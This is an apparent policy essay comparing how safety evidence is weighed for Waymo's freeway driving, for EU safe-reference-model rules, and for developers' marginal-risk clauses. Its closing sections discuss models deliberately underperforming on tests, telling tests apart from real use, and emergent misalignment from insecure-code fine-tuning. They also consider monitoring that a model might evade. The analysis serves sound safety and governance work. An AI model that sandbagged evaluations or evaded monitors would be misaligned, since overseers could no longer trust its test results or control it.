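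The DMV's decision therefore seems reasonable despite the large advantage. The DMV needs process evidence about why the earlier corrections failed, along with direct tests of the new ones. Waymo could drive its cars past cones, lane closures and police vehicles on a test track and report how often they make mistakes. It could also record what share of real closures its cars handle correctly with a specialist on board, because a dozen failures would be much more serious in 100 closures than in 100,000.

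Waymo doesn't treat its crash record as sufficient either. It describes the figures as "retrospective validation" and says it uses the methods in its safety case to decide whether the cars are ready. Waymo wrote in September 2026 that its driving system goes through a formal safety review before deployment on public roads, and that it had published the review's acceptance criteria.

An earlier account, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), explains the general approach. Waymo examines the vehicle and its hardware, how the software drives, and how the service operates, and it assesses the risks of each new setting separately. It approves a deployment only if it concludes that the cars won't create an unreasonable risk there. It then monitors whether the cars perform as well as it assumed in the review, and deals with problems that emerge.

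By that standard, a good record on city streets isn't enough to approve freeway driving. Waymo therefore sets itself requirements similar in kind to the DMV's, but it also decides whether it has met them. It put its cars back on the freeway in July after making corrections, and in November three of them drove into the same closure.

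## AI models judged against earlier or rival models

Unlike the crashes Waymo counted, the harms that most worry AI regulators, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon, are too rare and severe for anyone to calculate a rate ratio before release. Developers instead test what a model can do, and often compare it with an earlier model or a competitor's. If the other model is acceptable and the new one is no more dangerous, they can argue that the new one needs less scrutiny.

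### Safe reference models in the EU code

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) has detailed rules for this argument. They are in an appendix to the safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models. In August 2026 the code's official web page, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and mentioned no amendments.

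A company makes the comparison separately for each *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Every signatory must consider four: large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model can therefore qualify for relief on manipulation but not on cyberattacks.

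The company needs a *safe reference model* that meets these conditions:

- It was on the market before the code came out, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI law, must also have a report on it.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code takes this for granted for the company's own models. It does the same for other models only if the company has everything it would need to assess them fully, including the weights.
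- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference if it passes three tests:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible error. The company may ignore small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
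- The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

A low benchmark score counts in a model's favour here because the benchmarks measure what the model could help someone do. The copy of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu is more specific and calls for scores on both general abilities and abilities relevant to the risk.

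Companies must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and gaps in what they know about the reference. Unlike a non-inferiority margin, this one makes the comparison harder to pass. The code doesn't give a number for it.

| Usual duty | Relief for a qualifying model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders test the model before release | Excused for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Excused for that risk |
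| Send the AI Office a new report every six months, for the company's most capable models | Excused if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified |
| Publish a summary of the report where this helps to assess or reduce risk | Excused |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework on the same condition | Excused if all the company's models qualify |

The company still has to assess the model's risks, run its own tests and send the AI Office an initial report that justifies the comparison. It also has to update the report if something important changes.

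If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do everything it skipped. A serious incident or near miss involving the reference model can also require an update to the newer model's report. This makes sense because a flaw in one model may well exist in a closely related model.

### Whether a weak comparison is enough

A model gets this relief if it only matches its reference, much as US rules on aircraft and cars require only equal safety. But non-inferiority trials suggest that a claim of similarity needs better evidence about how the test was done, because a poor test can hide a real difference.

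Suppose that, with the right tools and instructions, an older model can complete 30 of 100 hacking tasks and a new one can complete 60. If testers use poor tools and each model completes only 20, the new one will appear as safe as the older one. A model that holds back during tests could produce the same result. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

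The code partly addresses this problem by applying its general testing rules even to the light benchmarks. Those rules require companies to bring out a model's full abilities and to minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. A company could also test a third model known to be more capable, much as a drug trial might include a placebo group. If the benchmark can't distinguish that model from the reference, it can't show that the new model is similar to the reference either.

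Chance also matters more when the models' scores are close. If two models each answer half the questions on a benchmark correctly, the company would need about 4,800 questions to be confident that the new model's true score is less than 2 percentage points higher. If the new model got only 40% right, about 130 questions would be enough. (Both numbers would usually be lower if the company compared the models' answers question by question.) A light benchmark is more convincing when the new model has a large advantage, but the code distinguishes large advantages from small ones only through its unspecified safety margin.

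Everything in the table involves people outside the company seeing the model or information about it. The company decides whether a model qualifies, and if one does, the public may never learn that the company relied on a comparison. The AI Office sees the justification and can run its own tests. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

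Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that access to this information isn't enough, because companies still partly decide what "safe" means and when a test is conclusive. The same problem affects the terms "negligible", "material" and "sufficiently wide" in the reference-model rules. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

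### What close relatives can share

The best argument for the relief is that many new models are closely based on old ones. A company might test a large model for months and then release a smaller one trained to imitate it, or a version adapted for legal work. If the company knows exactly what changed, most of the evidence about the original also applies to the new model. The code's preamble reflects this by allowing companies not to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

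Drug regulators similarly don't require the maker of a generic tablet to repeat the original trials. The maker usually has to show that the tablet has the same active ingredient and produces similar levels of the drug in the blood. In the US, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' blood levels has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. So a claim of similarity can rest on a small study if there is good independent reason to expect the two products to behave alike.

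However, blood levels are a good substitute for a trial because the drug acts through them, while the link between benchmark scores and real harm is much less certain. A small change to a model can also have surprising effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The new version gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none.

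That version was very closely related to a widely used model, and a benchmark of its abilities might not have shown that anything was wrong. The code's tests cover changes in a model's tendencies, but only those the company knows about or has reasonable grounds to suspect. For such cases, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has a sensible rule that developers should retest whatever a material change affects instead of relying on the earlier assessment. Material changes include changes to the training data, later training, design, tools or form of release.

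Requiring less of the other evidence therefore seems reasonable for a smaller model that imitates a thoroughly tested one and has no new tools. It is harder to defend for a model trained with a new method, even if that model gets the same scores.

It is also harder to defend when the reference model was on the market before July 2025, since that model may never have had a full assessment under the code. The comparison is then a bit like testing a new drug against an old one that nobody compared with a placebo. The exception will matter less over time, because a new model can benefit from it only if it is no more capable than a model from mid-2025 or earlier.

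### Rivals as the baseline

The code has another exemption that depends on a comparison. Companies normally have to protect a model's weights from theft, but not if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The exemption applies even if the downloadable model is unsafe.

This is an argument about *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds beyond what a chosen baseline already poses. It is persuasive when the baseline can substitute for the new model. A model that is weaker overall but better at virology could still be worth stealing, and the exemption's wording is unclear about whether such a model qualifies.

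Some developers apply the same reasoning to their own safety rules. Their *safety frameworks* describe which dangerous abilities they will test for and which safeguards they will then require, and a *marginal-risk clause* lets a company relax those requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully. The 2025 versions of three frameworks show the range:

- OpenAI could lower its required safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that another company had developed or released a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.
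- Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.
- Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Companies revise these documents often, but marginal-risk clauses were still under discussion when the AI Office met the code's signatories in July 2026. *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, from the digital-policy project CADE, describes the clauses as covering changes to a company's safety approach in response to competitors. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes them as covering decisions to advance a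 model's abilities. Weakening safeguards is quite different from building a more powerful model, but both accounts report the AI Office's view that companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

The developers' main reason is that safeguards achieve less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Anthropic argued that its contribution to the risk would then be small, and Google DeepMind argued that some protections lose much of their value to society unless they are widely adopted. A careful company that holds back alone might also lose customers and influence to a careless one.

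This reasoning depends on how easily people who want to misuse a model can switch to a competitor's. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at misuse. If everyone who is blocked switches, the safeguards prevent no harm. If 30% of them give up, the safeguards prevent 27% of the attempted misuse. A company that wants to invoke its clause should have evidence about how many people would switch, as well as about what the competitor's model can do.

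Evidence about the competitor's model may be hard to get. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* says that different companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The EU's reference-model rules reduce this problem by requiring good knowledge of the reference model. That requirement mostly excludes competitors' secret models, which are the models that marginal-risk clauses are about.

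### How a shared baseline can drift

Ziosi and colleagues object that AI developers have no common baseline. Some compare a model with human performance, some with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model and some with competitors' models. Two companies can therefore both report a small marginal risk but mean different things by it.

A moving baseline can also hide an increase in the total risk. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows its new model to be up to 10% riskier than the other's latest. If every release used the full 10%, the risk would be about 2.6 times the starting level after ten releases and about 6.7 times after twenty. Both companies could still truthfully report that each new model was only slightly riskier than what was already available. If the original model were kept as a fixed baseline, the second release would exceed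 the 10% limit.

Ziosi and colleagues, citing Alaga and Chen, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They add, citing Williams and others, that competitive benchmarking between companies may make it worse while creating a false sense of safety. The process resembles the gradual loss of benefit when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, except that drug regulators can go back to the best available treatment. Nobody can easily undo the release of riskier AI models, especially if anyone can download them.

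The total risk can be large even if every company's marginal risk is zero. Suppose three companies offer equally dangerous models without safeguards, and together these create a 3% chance of a disaster each year. If an attacker needs only one model, withdrawing any single one changes nothing, because two others remain. Each company can say that it adds no risk, and a regulator who adds up their marginal risks gets zero instead of 3%. The companies could still prevent the disaster by acting together.

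Each developer's reasoning can be correct for that company and still lead to a bad outcome for everyone. A regulator that covers all of them can require the same safeguards from each, so none has to act alone. OpenAI's condition is that its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's. Without such a regulator, this condition limits the damage but doesn't stop the decline if the competitor keeps weakening its own safeguards.

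A stated limit on total risk would at least make the drift visible. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues thought could let companies weaken their standards together. The scores cover only written commitments, so actual practice could be better or worse.

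The nuclear industry uses fixed risk limits, so a new reactor doesn't get a looser limit just because a neighbouring one is dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues cite British rules under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

Small gains in ability could also build up under the EU's reference-model rules, since a qualifying model can become the reference for the next one. But whatever the comparison shows, the code requires each new model's risks to be acceptable, judged against risk levels that the company defines by what a model can do. This protects against such a buildup only if the company sets the levels sensibly and doesn't keep raising them.

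### Distance below a danger threshold

These levels give developers another kind of margin, the distance between what a model can do and what would be dangerous, which doesn't depend on what competitors release. A model that can barely start a complicated cyberattack is far below a threshold set at completing one, so testers would have to make a very large mistake to miss the danger.

The EU code requires a safety margin here too, which must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's abilities, improvements to the model after the assessment, and people finding ways around the safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' frameworks differ in where they set thresholds, how often they test, and how much buffer they leave between test results and thresholds.

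The size of the buffer has to depend on how quickly models improve. Suppose the danger threshold is being able to complete hacking tasks that would take an expert 40 hours, and the length of task new models can complete doubles every four months.

| Longest task the model can manage in tests | Time until new models reach the threshold | Time left if the tests understate ability by half |
|---|---|---|
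| 5 hours | 12 months | 8 months |
| 10 hours | 8 months | 4 months |
| 20 hours | 4 months | none |

In the top row, a company could make a twofold testing error and still discover the problem at its next six-monthly test. In the bottom row, the same error would mean that the model had already reached the threshold. A longer distance therefore justifies lighter testing for a while, much as a large advantage can remain after allowing for measurement error. But this justification lasts only for a limited time, and better tools can shorten that time for a model already on the market.

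A threshold is also only an indirect measure of harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that measures of ability often leave out circumstances, such as who might want to carry out an attack. These measures also reveal little about some harms, including violations of fundamental rights. For example, a model far below every weapons threshold could still discriminate against job applicants.

### When limited ability stops being a reason for confidence

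In October 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. *Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The review reached a reassuring conclusion, mainly because of the models' limited ability.

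One can consistently accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the evidence for it. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, its aims matter less, and so do gaps in the evidence about them. But METR's doubt about its own methods seriously qualifies the conclusion, because finding no sign of high risk means less if the methods could have missed it. The same is true of a drug trial that finds no difference but might not have been able to detect one.

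Stelling and colleagues list three common arguments that an advanced model is safe: it can't do the dangerous thing (*inability*), safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (*control*), or it is unlikely to try (*alignment*). As models become more capable, inability stops being a reason for confidence, and control or alignment arguments have to replace it.

The most useful evidence for control comes from deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. A company can have experts, or another model, try to get harmful actions past its monitoring, and report how many succeed. It also has to show that the monitoring covers everywhere the model works. Outsiders need to see enough of the failures to judge the safeguards for themselves, because a company could leave the most worrying failures out of its public report.

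Alignment is harder to demonstrate by counting failures. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 realistic tests, its true rate of serious misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At a million tasks a day, that would be 300 incidents a day, and monitoring that caught 99% of them would still miss three. The tests are even weaker evidence if the model can distinguish them from real use, so a company would also need evidence about how training shaped the model and, if possible, about what happens inside it when it makes decisions.

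Comparison with an earlier model can be particularly misleading. Suppose the old and new models both attempt something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, but the old one succeeds in 1 attempt out of 1,000 and the new one in 1 out of 10. The new model is no worse aligned, yet it does 100 times as much harm. Even if it made 80% fewer attempts than the old one, it would do 20 times as much harm.
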